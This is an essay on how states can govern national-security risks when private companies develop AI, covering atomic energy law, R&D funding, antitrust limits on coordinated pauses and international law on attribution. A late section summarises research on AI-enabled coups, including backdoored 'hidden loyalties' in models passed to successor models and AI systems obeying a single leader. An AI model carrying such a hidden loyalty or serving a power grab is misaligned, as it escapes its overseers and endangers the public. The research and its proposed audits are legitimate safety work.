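# The role of states in national security when private companies develop AI and other emerging technologies

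## How security technology moved from governments to companies

National security is the protection of a country's people, territory and institutions against serious harm, such as armed attack, espionage and sabotage. Governments have long treated it as their task. For much of the twentieth century they also paid for the technology it depended on, and in some fields they owned it. Private companies now develop much of that technology, largely with their own money and for civilian customers, while the public still looks to the state for protection. Governments therefore have to work out what they can do about technology they do not control, and what they are responsible for when it causes harm.

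An emerging technology is one that is still changing so fast that nobody can yet judge its uses and dangers well. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, for example, the U.S. Congress wrote that the effects of atomic energy on civilian life "cannot now be determined". A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or harmful uses. The same satellite image, for instance, can help a farmer or an artillery crew. General-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, is dual-use to an unusual degree because one product serves civilians, armies and criminals. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the leading developers. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a lot of money and computing power, but they are stored as computer files, and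 anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

### The atomic monopoly and the telephone monopoly

The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under the Army. After the war, Congress gave the state a near-complete monopoly on the technology through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The Commission took over the government's atomic plants, materials, weapons and technical records. It also became the only lawful owner of plants that could produce significant quantities of fissionable material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb), though others could still own research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. All fissionable material in the country became the Commission's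 property, and previous holders were compensated. The Act banned private manufacture of atomic weapons, and the Commission itself could make them only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

The secrecy rules went further than the rules on ownership. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the Commission cleared for publication. The definition made no exception for private work, so a scientist's own calculations could fall under it. Anyone who passed such data on with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. Contractors could not give staff access to the data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had looked into each person's character, associations and loyalty. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful solely for atomic weapons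 or for producing fissionable material, and had to report such inventions to the Commission.

The Commission could still hire companies to run its plants, provided that they reported on their work, accepted frequent inspections and followed its security rules. The companies supplied labour and skill, while the state kept the plants, the product and control over the knowledge.

Congress loosened the arrangement eight years later. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and operate nuclear facilities, including reactors, under licence from the Commission. Commercial licences lasted up to forty years, and holders had to meet safety standards and give the Commission any technical information it thought necessary for security and public safety. Companies under foreign control could not hold these licences. The government kept title to the nuclear material, and private nuclear weapons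 remained banned. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back material and order the operation of private plants, paying compensation for any damage. The government later lost its exclusive title to the material. The U.S. Code (2023) now provides for control of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others", and the code's editorial notes, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, date those words to 1964. Between 1946 and 1964, Congress gave up much of the government's ownership of a very dangerous technology but kept control through licences, inspections and emergency powers.

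A private company, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network until its break-up in 1984. The government tolerated its monopoly and in return regulated its prices and services. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor. In *Non-State Entities and National Security*, David Kris (2026), a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, gives AT&T as an example of how closely the state once regulated companies that mattered to security. He writes that such companies often had little choice but to do what the state wanted, especially in wars and crises.

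### Who pays for research

Spending on research and development (R&D), the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into products, is a rough measure of who directs new technology. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's statistics office for science, has figures going back to 1953. Federal R&D funding peaked as a share of the economy in 1964, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). In 2024, business funded $592 billion of R&D and the federal government $148 billion, out of a total of $792 billion in 2017 dollars, according to the latest estimates in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

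| US research and development | 1964 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of funding | 67% | 19% |
| Business share of funding | 31% | 75% |
| Federal funding as a share of GDP | 1.86% | 0.63% |
| Business funding as a share of GDP | 0.86% | 2.54% |
| Share of federally funded work that companies carried out | 57% | 19% |

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding and Performance* (2022) attributes the shift between 1964 and 2000 to faster growth in business spending, not to federal cuts. Adjusted for inflation, federal funding nearly doubled between 1964 and 2024, while business funding grew about sixteenfold. As a share of the economy, however, federal funding fell by two-thirds.

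The last row of the table, which comes from the breakdown of federal money in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, matters most for the question of control. Companies already carried out more than half of federally funded research in 1964, but because Washington paid for the work, it could choose what to develop and attach conditions to the result. It has lost much of this leverage because federal money for company research has since fallen from about $45 billion to $28 billion a year in constant dollars, while the companies' own research budgets have grown enormously.

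These totals cover everything from medicines to car engines, so they don't show who leads in any particular security technology. They also obscure the federal government's strength in basic research. It was still the largest funder of such research in 2024, with 40.6% of the total, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. The federal share of basic and applied research combined fell less steeply, from 63% in the mid-1960s to 34% in 2022, according to NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*. Business paid for 87% of development, the stage at which a finding becomes a working satellite or model, in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

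The gap is even wider in AI. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, including $285.9 billion in the United States, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). These figures cover venture capital and similar private financing, but not what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres and equipment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that five of those companies were set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The US government's AI contracts and grants came to about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, by Stanford HAI's calculation. US private investment in 2025 alone was fourteen times that amount. The comparison is loose, because buying a stake in a company is different from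 paying for a product or a study, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

China is a partial exception. Private AI investment there was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but that figure understates total investment because state-run funds also put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

The US government is becoming a major buyer from an AI industry that it did relatively little to finance. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, recommended that federal funding for non-defence AI research reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025. The actual figure was about $3.3 billion, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Federal purchasing of AI is growing much faster than this research funding. *Where does federal AI spending stand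 in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. It reports $7.2 billion in committed funds and a potential value of $91.8 billion, nearly 99% of it at the Defense Department.

### What moved, and why suppliers can now refuse

Kris argues that companies, universities and individuals also have better access than they had in the late twentieth century to the technology, data and talent that defence and intelligence work needs. Governments once played a key role in developing microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet. Companies now often lead in cloud computing, advanced semiconductors, biometrics, autonomous systems and probably quantum computing. Armed forces increasingly buy commercial products instead of developing their own.

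Control of data shifted to companies because of the internet's business model. Companies that offer free services earn money by collecting personal information, and data brokers combine and resell the records people leave in daily life. According to Kris, the data in these markets far exceeds what American intelligence agencies could lawfully collect by other means. Large technology companies also see more of what happens online than some government agencies do, and they are routinely the first to detect a cyberattack and identify who is behind it.

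Better working conditions have drawn specialists out of government, including experts in intercepting communications and interpreting satellite imagery. Intelligence agencies use large numbers of contractors even for their core work. The US director of national intelligence acknowledged in 2024 that the private sector had skills and knowledge that the government lacked in critical fields.

Kris concedes that the contrast "can be overstated". The chemical company DuPont invented Teflon, which the Apollo space programme used, so private invention mattered in the earlier period too. States are probably still ahead in cryptography, and the roles of government and industry in vaccine development have varied from one crisis to the next. The contrast also depends partly on Kris's baseline, the late twentieth century, when the state was unusually strong. There are older cases of private power in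 matters of war, such as the British East India Company and the privateers of the American Revolution. The research figures broadly support his account of technology. For data and talent he relies more on examples and on statements by officials, who may have budgets or partnerships to promote.

Governments can depend on private suppliers without losing much control, as they did for decades with their defence contractors, which rarely refused them anything. Kris gives three reasons why today's suppliers can refuse.

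Traditional defence contractors earned their money from the US government and the foreign armed forces it approved, so they had a strong incentive to do what it wanted. Boeing, with its large airliner business, was a partial exception. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, depend on civilian and foreign customers. They can afford to lose a government contract, and may lose other business if they accept one that their customers dislike.

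They also increasingly sell services where the older companies sold goods. An army can use a tank it has bought as it likes, but it needs the supplier's cooperation every day to use a cloud or satellite service. Kris stresses that a company that helps to run an operation finds it harder to disclaim moral responsibility for the outcome, and so comes under more pressure to set limits. The supplier's practical ability to withhold a continuing service seems at least as important. Elon Musk's limits on the use of the Starlink satellite network in Ukraine and Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its AI both depended on this ability.

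Kris's remaining reason is looser regulation. No single company dominates today's security market as AT&T dominated telephones, and the rules that apply to suppliers are narrower, even during armed conflicts. Public support for security work is also less dependable. Technology companies cooperated more with US agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but less after 2013, when former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance. Companies then began to resist demands for data and adopted encryption that makes messages unreadable to outsiders.

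Kris does not count how often suppliers refuse, and some refusals do not last. In 2018, Google declined to continue helping the Pentagon with AI in Project Maven, but it later reversed its decision. Military contracts may also move AI companies closer to the position of the old defence contractors, although the $7.2 billion that Denford and colleagues found is still small compared with what the technology industry invests in a year.

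### What a state can do

A government that neither owns nor finances a technology still has several ways to influence it, and can take ownership as a last resort. Each has some counterpart in the atomic energy laws of 1946 and 1954. A state can:

- learn what companies are building, through tests, inspections and reports;
- set duties for developers, by law or through voluntary pledges;
- forbid a release, a sale or an export;
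- buy the technology, and bargain over how it may use what it buys;
- protect companies from spies and thieves;
- delegate security work to companies, such as detecting cyberattacks or screening orders for synthetic DNA;
- own all or part of a company, or develop the technology itself.

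## Arguments for and against making the state responsible

A government may be able to influence a technology that it neither owns nor pays for, but it doesn't follow that it should. People who call the state "responsible" for security when companies build AI may be making any of three claims:

- The state must ensure security. It answers politically and morally for its people's safety, whoever creates the danger. This is the duty to protect.
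- The state must regulate. It has to set rules for companies and enforce them.
- The state must control development. It has to decide which systems companies build and when, or build them itself.

People often hold these claims together, but a person can accept one and reject the next. Someone who accepts the duty to protect may still oppose regulation because they expect good intelligence work and strong cyber defences to make people safer than rules for developers would. Someone who favours regulation may oppose control. The atomic energy law of 1954, for example, regulated companies through licences but let them own reactors. None of the claims concerns a state's legal liability to other countries, which international law covers separately.

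### Protection as the basis of authority

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for the duty to protect in *Leviathan* (1651). He reasoned that people with no common power over them live in constant fear of violence, and can escape it only by giving up the use of force to a sovereign. Their obligation to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. A government that leaves its people open to a grave danger therefore undermines its claim to obedience. This reasoning applies whether the danger comes from a foreign army or a company's software.

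Writers often pair Hobbes with the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Weber was describing states without justifying them. He thought a state couldn't be defined by its aims, because states have pursued nearly every aim there is. His definition adds a practical point to Hobbes's moral one. An AI company that catches a customer planning an attack can close the account and call the police, but it can't lawfully arrest anyone or strike back.

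Hobbes's argument gives the state a duty to protect its people but leaves the means open. A state could meet the duty by regulating AI companies, by owning them, or by leaving them alone and hardening hospitals and power grids against attack. Hobbes wanted a sovereign with almost unlimited power. John Locke objected a generation later that people would be foolish to escape the dangers they pose to one another by submitting to a ruler who could do them far greater harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes much the same view of AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that the state has a legitimate and often existential interest in protecting its population, but that too much power in its hands leads to tyranny.

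### Public goods and external costs

The economic argument for making the state responsible rests on the idea of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. National defence is the standard example. A company that stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model also provides a public good, because it protects millions of people who are not its customers. If it chooses not to, it creates an externality, a cost that its decision imposes on others. Companies weigh the price of a safeguard against their own losses. If most of the harm from an accident or theft would fall on others, they will spend too little unless the state, the only body with power over all of them, makes them take that harm into account.

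A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. A developer is considering a $500 million safeguard for its model weights that would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 6%. A theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $50 billion, mostly through cyberattacks that the thieves carry out with the model. The safeguard's expected value is 4% of these losses, which is $80 million for the company and $2 billion for everyone else.

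| | Loss from a theft | Expected gain from the safeguard | Gain after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $2 billion | $80 million | −$420 million |
| Everyone else | $50 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion (they pay nothing) |
| Society as a whole | $52 billion | $2.08 billion | $1.58 billion |

The company declines to buy the safeguard, and its managers have judged their own interests correctly. They would buy it only if a theft cost the company at least $12.5 billion.

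Competition can discourage safety work, because a company that spends time or money on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that companies have very strong commercial reasons to launch fast. She expects any check required before a release to be rushed as a result. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. These would also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released, which staff could misuse or spies could steal.

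Regulation is one of several remedies. In the example, the state could order the company to install the safeguard, pay it a little over $420 million to do so, or make it liable for the full $52 billion. Full liability would lead the company to buy the safeguard voluntarily, and officials would not need to know which safeguards work. But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion, the safeguard is worth at most $400 million to it, and it would still not buy it. Victims would also have to prove that the company was at fault for a crime that someone else committed. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but does not think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes him on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees that liability is not enough.

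The best reply to the economic argument is that the government doesn't know the numbers either. If the same safeguard cut the chance of theft only from 10% to 9.5%, it would be worth $260 million to society, and an order to install it would waste $240 million. Regulation also harms people outside the company. A company earns only part of the value of a medicine that its model helps to discover, so much of the harm from a delay falls on the patients waiting for that medicine.

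Competition also puts some pressure on companies to adopt safer practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and Amodei says those employers then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real". Concern for reputation will work best for practices that job candidates can see and care about, and is much less likely to lead a company to spend $500 million on a safeguard deep inside a data centre.

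The argument gives good support for some form of state intervention where harm to outsiders could be large, but it supports state control of development only if rules, subsidies and liability all fail.

### Companies do not answer to voters

Decisions about war, policing and mass danger affect everyone, and in a democracy the people affected should be able to remove those who make them. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, so the government should make these decisions. *AI Companies and the State* (2026), by the policy organisation Boston Global Forum, proposes the rule that companies may have freedom to innovate but no "private sovereignty" over national security. It warns that companies with strategic AI and full autonomy could shape a country's security without democratic accountability, and that in a crisis nobody would know who was responsible for what.

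Some company leaders accept part of this. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), because they control large data centres, know best how to use frontier models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei, who proposes to set the pace, runs the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

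The counterargument is that elections are a weak form of accountability, and secrecy makes them weaker. Voters seldom learn what an intelligence agency does with a model, let alone vote on it. Companies, meanwhile, do answer to courts, regulators, customers and the press. The argument from elections also doesn't apply in countries without free elections, and it is weak for foreigners, who can't vote out Anthropic's board or the US president. It still supports leaving the final decision on the use of force and on grave public dangers to institutions that the public can, at least in principle, replace, and this is compatible with private development. Boston Global Forum itself opposes replacing private innovation with state control, and instead proposes contracts with audits, incident reports and enforceable remedies.

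### The precedent of earlier technologies

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that every previous dual-use technology that changed the balance of power between states came under government authority, and that AI, as another such technology, will too. Grogan treats the US government's decision in early 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a sign that this was already happening, and expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified branch built for national security.

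In the US, state authority over atomic energy meant public ownership in 1946 but mostly licensing by 1964, so the precedent can't show which of the two AI needs. The government gave up much of its control over some other strategic technologies. It financed the early internet, then handed its main network over to commercial operators in the 1990s. It also treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, but dropped most of those limits by 2000 because the software was already spreading abroad and online business depended on it.

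Encryption may be a closer parallel to AI than uranium is. Uranium is scarce, and enriching it takes plants that are hard to hide. Frontier AI resembles uranium while a company is training a model, because training takes a large data centre, but once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, as with encryption. Grogan sees open weights as a gain for state power, because a government that has its own copy of a model doesn't depend on the vendor's permission. Open weights do help the government as a user, but they also make it harder for the government to protect the country, since criminals and hostile states can have the same model.

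Even a perfect historical record would show only what states tend to do, so a conclusion about what they should do needs a further reason, such as the duty to protect or the external costs of private risk.

### Coordinating rivals under antitrust law

Companies may still be unable to slow down even if they agree that doing so would make everyone safer. Competitors will overtake any company that slows down alone, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. Only the state can change that law or order all of them to slow down, so the state has to be involved if safety ever requires a joint slowdown.

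The first step is a collective action problem. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives an example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. None could be confident that the others would follow.

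The legal step rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

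The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses first, followed by other developers with similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and decide when they must pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they would also prove an agreement in court.

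A safety defence might not succeed under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But even if a company would win in the end, its lawyers have to consider years of litigation and the risk of damages of three times the loss.

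The question became practical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed three steps: giving independent evaluators employee-level access at each company, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that companies did not need to wait for an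 exemption or a new law to begin.

Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would leave customers with less for their money. They also cite a July 2026 statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, which described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to private agreement as a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public posts supporting an essay are much weaker evidence of that than a signed contract. Still, the suit shows that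 companies can be sued even for discussing a slowdown openly.

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has found little support in Washington. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April, before the essay, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the government wanted a strong AI industry without unlawful collaboration. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the most powerful companies in history an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust protection. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out, according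 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Specialists see more room for joint safety work within existing law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that developers had already shown they lack the incentive to be safe and should be regulated in advance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds more scope for cooperation than the dispute over a waiver suggests. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead offered Congress a model in the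 existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

The claim that only the state can lawfully coordinate rivals is therefore too broad. Companies can adopt safeguards on their own, and they can probably set some technical standards together. The claim is close to correct for a binding joint pause, because a waiver, a review letter and a statute are all acts of the state. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If the law required every developer to stop at a given level of danger, complying would not be a conspiracy. The coordination argument supports regulation more directly than any of the others, but someone who thinks a slowdown is unnecessary has no reason to accept it.

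### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching case for state power. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make from everyday materials. Real bombs turned out to need scarce material and large plants, but physicists could not have known that before they did the work.

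Bostrom argues that if invention continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Those conditions are states that cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting in secret, weak global governance, and a population varied enough to include some people who would use such capabilities destructively. Nobody can count on the world to give up research or on everyone to become peaceful. He concludes that a vulnerable world could stabilise itself only with extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both, because punishment after the event would come too late.

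AI could fit this pattern if a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than the tests and release rules he now proposes.

Bostrom offers the hypothesis as a possibility to take seriously and doesn't claim to have proved it. He also recognises that a tyrant could make equally good use of the surveillance needed to stop every lone attacker. If a state gains such powers early and the expected danger never arrives, it has created a risk of abuse without any benefit. The case for preventive powers is stronger where they can be narrow. While only a few companies can train frontier models, a government can monitor only those companies, but once dangerous weights are public, it would have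 to monitor anyone with suitable hardware. Even people who find Bostrom's wider conclusion repellent therefore have a reason to support early action aimed at developers. Since a black ball could come from any country, no state could meet the danger alone.

### Expertise and speed

The most common objection to regulation is that governments don't know enough and move too slowly. Amodei, who supports regulation, cites two arguments behind this objection. The first, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make the right decision about complicated trade-offs. The second, the Collingridge dilemma, is that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Congress can also take several years to pass a law, while Felstead reports that METR, which tests AI, has found that the length of software task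 an AI system can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months.

In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic after a warning about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Government and industry had no shared view of how severe a jailbreak must be to cause alarm, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). One person familiar with the events told Axios that a common severity scale might have made the controls unnecessary.

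Part of this ignorance is chosen. The Biden administration required developers to report on their models, and President Trump scrapped the requirement. A government can hire specialists, require companies to disclose their tests, or license private evaluators and inspect their work. Anthropic's position changed with the evidence. When the risks were unclear, it argued for disclosure alone because early rules might miss the real dangers. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Slow legislatures are a reason to let an agency update the technical standards under a law that seldom changes, which is how governments regulate aircraft. The objection is stronger against state control of development, because an official who struggles to judge one company's test results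 is unlikely to run the whole research programme better than the people who run it now.

### Falling behind rival states

Rules slow companies down, which may let a rival country with fewer scruples take the lead. If AI decides military power, losing the lead could damage security more than the accidents the rules prevent. Members and allies of the Trump administration have pressed this argument hardest. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. According to Huamani, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

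Fear of losing the American edge over China has already shaped US policy. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 asked developers to submit models for voluntary testing for 30 days before general release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The paper lists this loss among the government's fears.

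The objection is stronger the longer the delay and the shorter the lead. Thirty days of testing shorten the lead by at most a month, and by less if the developer does other work in the meantime. Amodei hopes for a much longer delay, "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and says that coordination could achieve this without giving up the American lead. That can be true only if the lead is longer than the delay, or if China slows down too. His answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

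Some rules improve safety and also help a country compete. A duty to guard model weights against theft, for example, makes accidents and misuse less likely and keeps a rival from getting for free what an American company spent billions to develop. The objection that regulation helps rivals applies least to such rules and most to a long slowdown by one country alone.

### Capture and retaliation

Officials with power over an industry may come to serve it, which economists call regulatory capture. Large companies can afford lawyers and tests that would ruin a small competitor, so they may welcome rules that seem to burden them. According to The Decoder, Sacks accused Anthropic of this when it supported California's transparency law, and said that exaggerated warnings were harming start-ups. Amodei denied it. Companies more ordinarily capture a regulator by lobbying for weaker rules, and the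 cut from 90 days to 30 looks more like that.

The opposite danger is that officials use the same powers against companies they dislike. On 5 June 2026, a national security directive told US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House notes that some experts saw the directive as a response to the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic. Anthropic has accused the government of retaliation. An official who can block the release of any model can threaten a company's whole income, and the threat alone may be enough to make the company comply.

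Both dangers are reasons to write powers narrowly. Anthropic's legislative proposal would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so most start-ups would be exempt. It would let the government block a release only over the four listed risks and after a third-party assessment, with safeguards against political favouritism. These limits would help, but how much depends on who appoints the assessors and whether courts can review a decision before the company has lost its market. The problem also exists without a statute. The United States acted in June 2026 through executive orders and ad hoc requests, which give a company fewer protections than a law with defined grounds and a right of appeal.

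### Private checks on the state, and AI-enabled coups

Some people want companies to stay independent because the state itself can be a threat. They can point to the encryption that companies adopted after the Snowden disclosures, and to Anthropic's refusal of certain military and surveillance uses. On this view, state control of AI development would take away companies' ability to refuse the state's demands, which few other organizations have.

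Companies can check the state's power by refusing to work with it, but this check is unreliable. The people who refuse are unelected, may reject lawful requests as well as unlawful ones, and can change their minds when a contract is large enough, as Google did after leaving Project Maven. One company's refusal also has little effect if a competitor is ready to take its place. Courts and legislatures have a better claim to limit the state, and a private refusal is most valuable when it gives them time to act.

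*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a more radical version of the worry. Anyone who seizes power has always needed the help of many others, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, and their refusal has stopped coups before. If AI systems could do their work, a handful of leaders might no longer need them. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to later models it helps create. Or a small group could have sole access to the best systems for long enough to outplan and outfight everyone else.

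Such a coup has never happened, and it would take systems able to replace soldiers and officials on a large scale. The argument depends only on the loss of a safeguard that democracies have rarely had to think about, so it applies even if the government isn't particularly wicked. It is strongest against state control of development, because a single national project would put the most powerful systems and the army under the same few people. But the researchers also count the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters, so private ownership doesn't remove the risk. They propose spreading access to the most capable systems among several institutions, having outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and building military AI that follows the law rather than one person. Amodei likewise wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. A developer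 might adopt some of these measures voluntarily, but only a state can impose them on its own army.

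## What international law makes states answer for

Besides their duty to protect their own people, states answer to one another and to people whose rights they have promised to respect, but only when they break a specific obligation. The main statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually called the 2001 Articles. The Commission is a group of legal experts elected by the United Nations General Assembly. The Assembly took note of the Articles in December 2001 but never turned them into a treaty. Courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

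Under the Articles, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. A private company's conduct usually fails attribution, the legal test of whether conduct counts as the state's own. The state may still have breached its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. It is then responsible for its own failure to act, not for what the company did.

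### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

Four of the Articles matter most for technology companies.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, police and armed forces | An army unit uses AI software to choose targets |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity | A private security firm guards prisoners under powers given by statute |
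| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | An intelligence agency tells a company to break into a foreign network |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government takes over a hostage-taking that private citizens began |

An AI developer does not become a state organ by selling to the army or by being owned by the state. The Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state directs the conduct in question. When a state organ acts, however, the state can't avoid responsibility by showing that its officials disobeyed orders, because Article 7 covers organs that exceed their authority.

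Article 5 applies to few AI companies. It would probably cover a company that decided asylum claims under statutory powers, but probably not one that merely tests its own models at a ministry's request. The Articles do not define governmental authority, and according to the commentary, its meaning depends partly on a society's history and traditions. The scope of Article 5 is therefore open to argument as companies take on more security work.

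The leading example of Article 11 is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The militants who stormed it were not acting for the state at first. Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to keep the hostages. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1980 that this made the occupation an act of the state, which praise alone would not have done.

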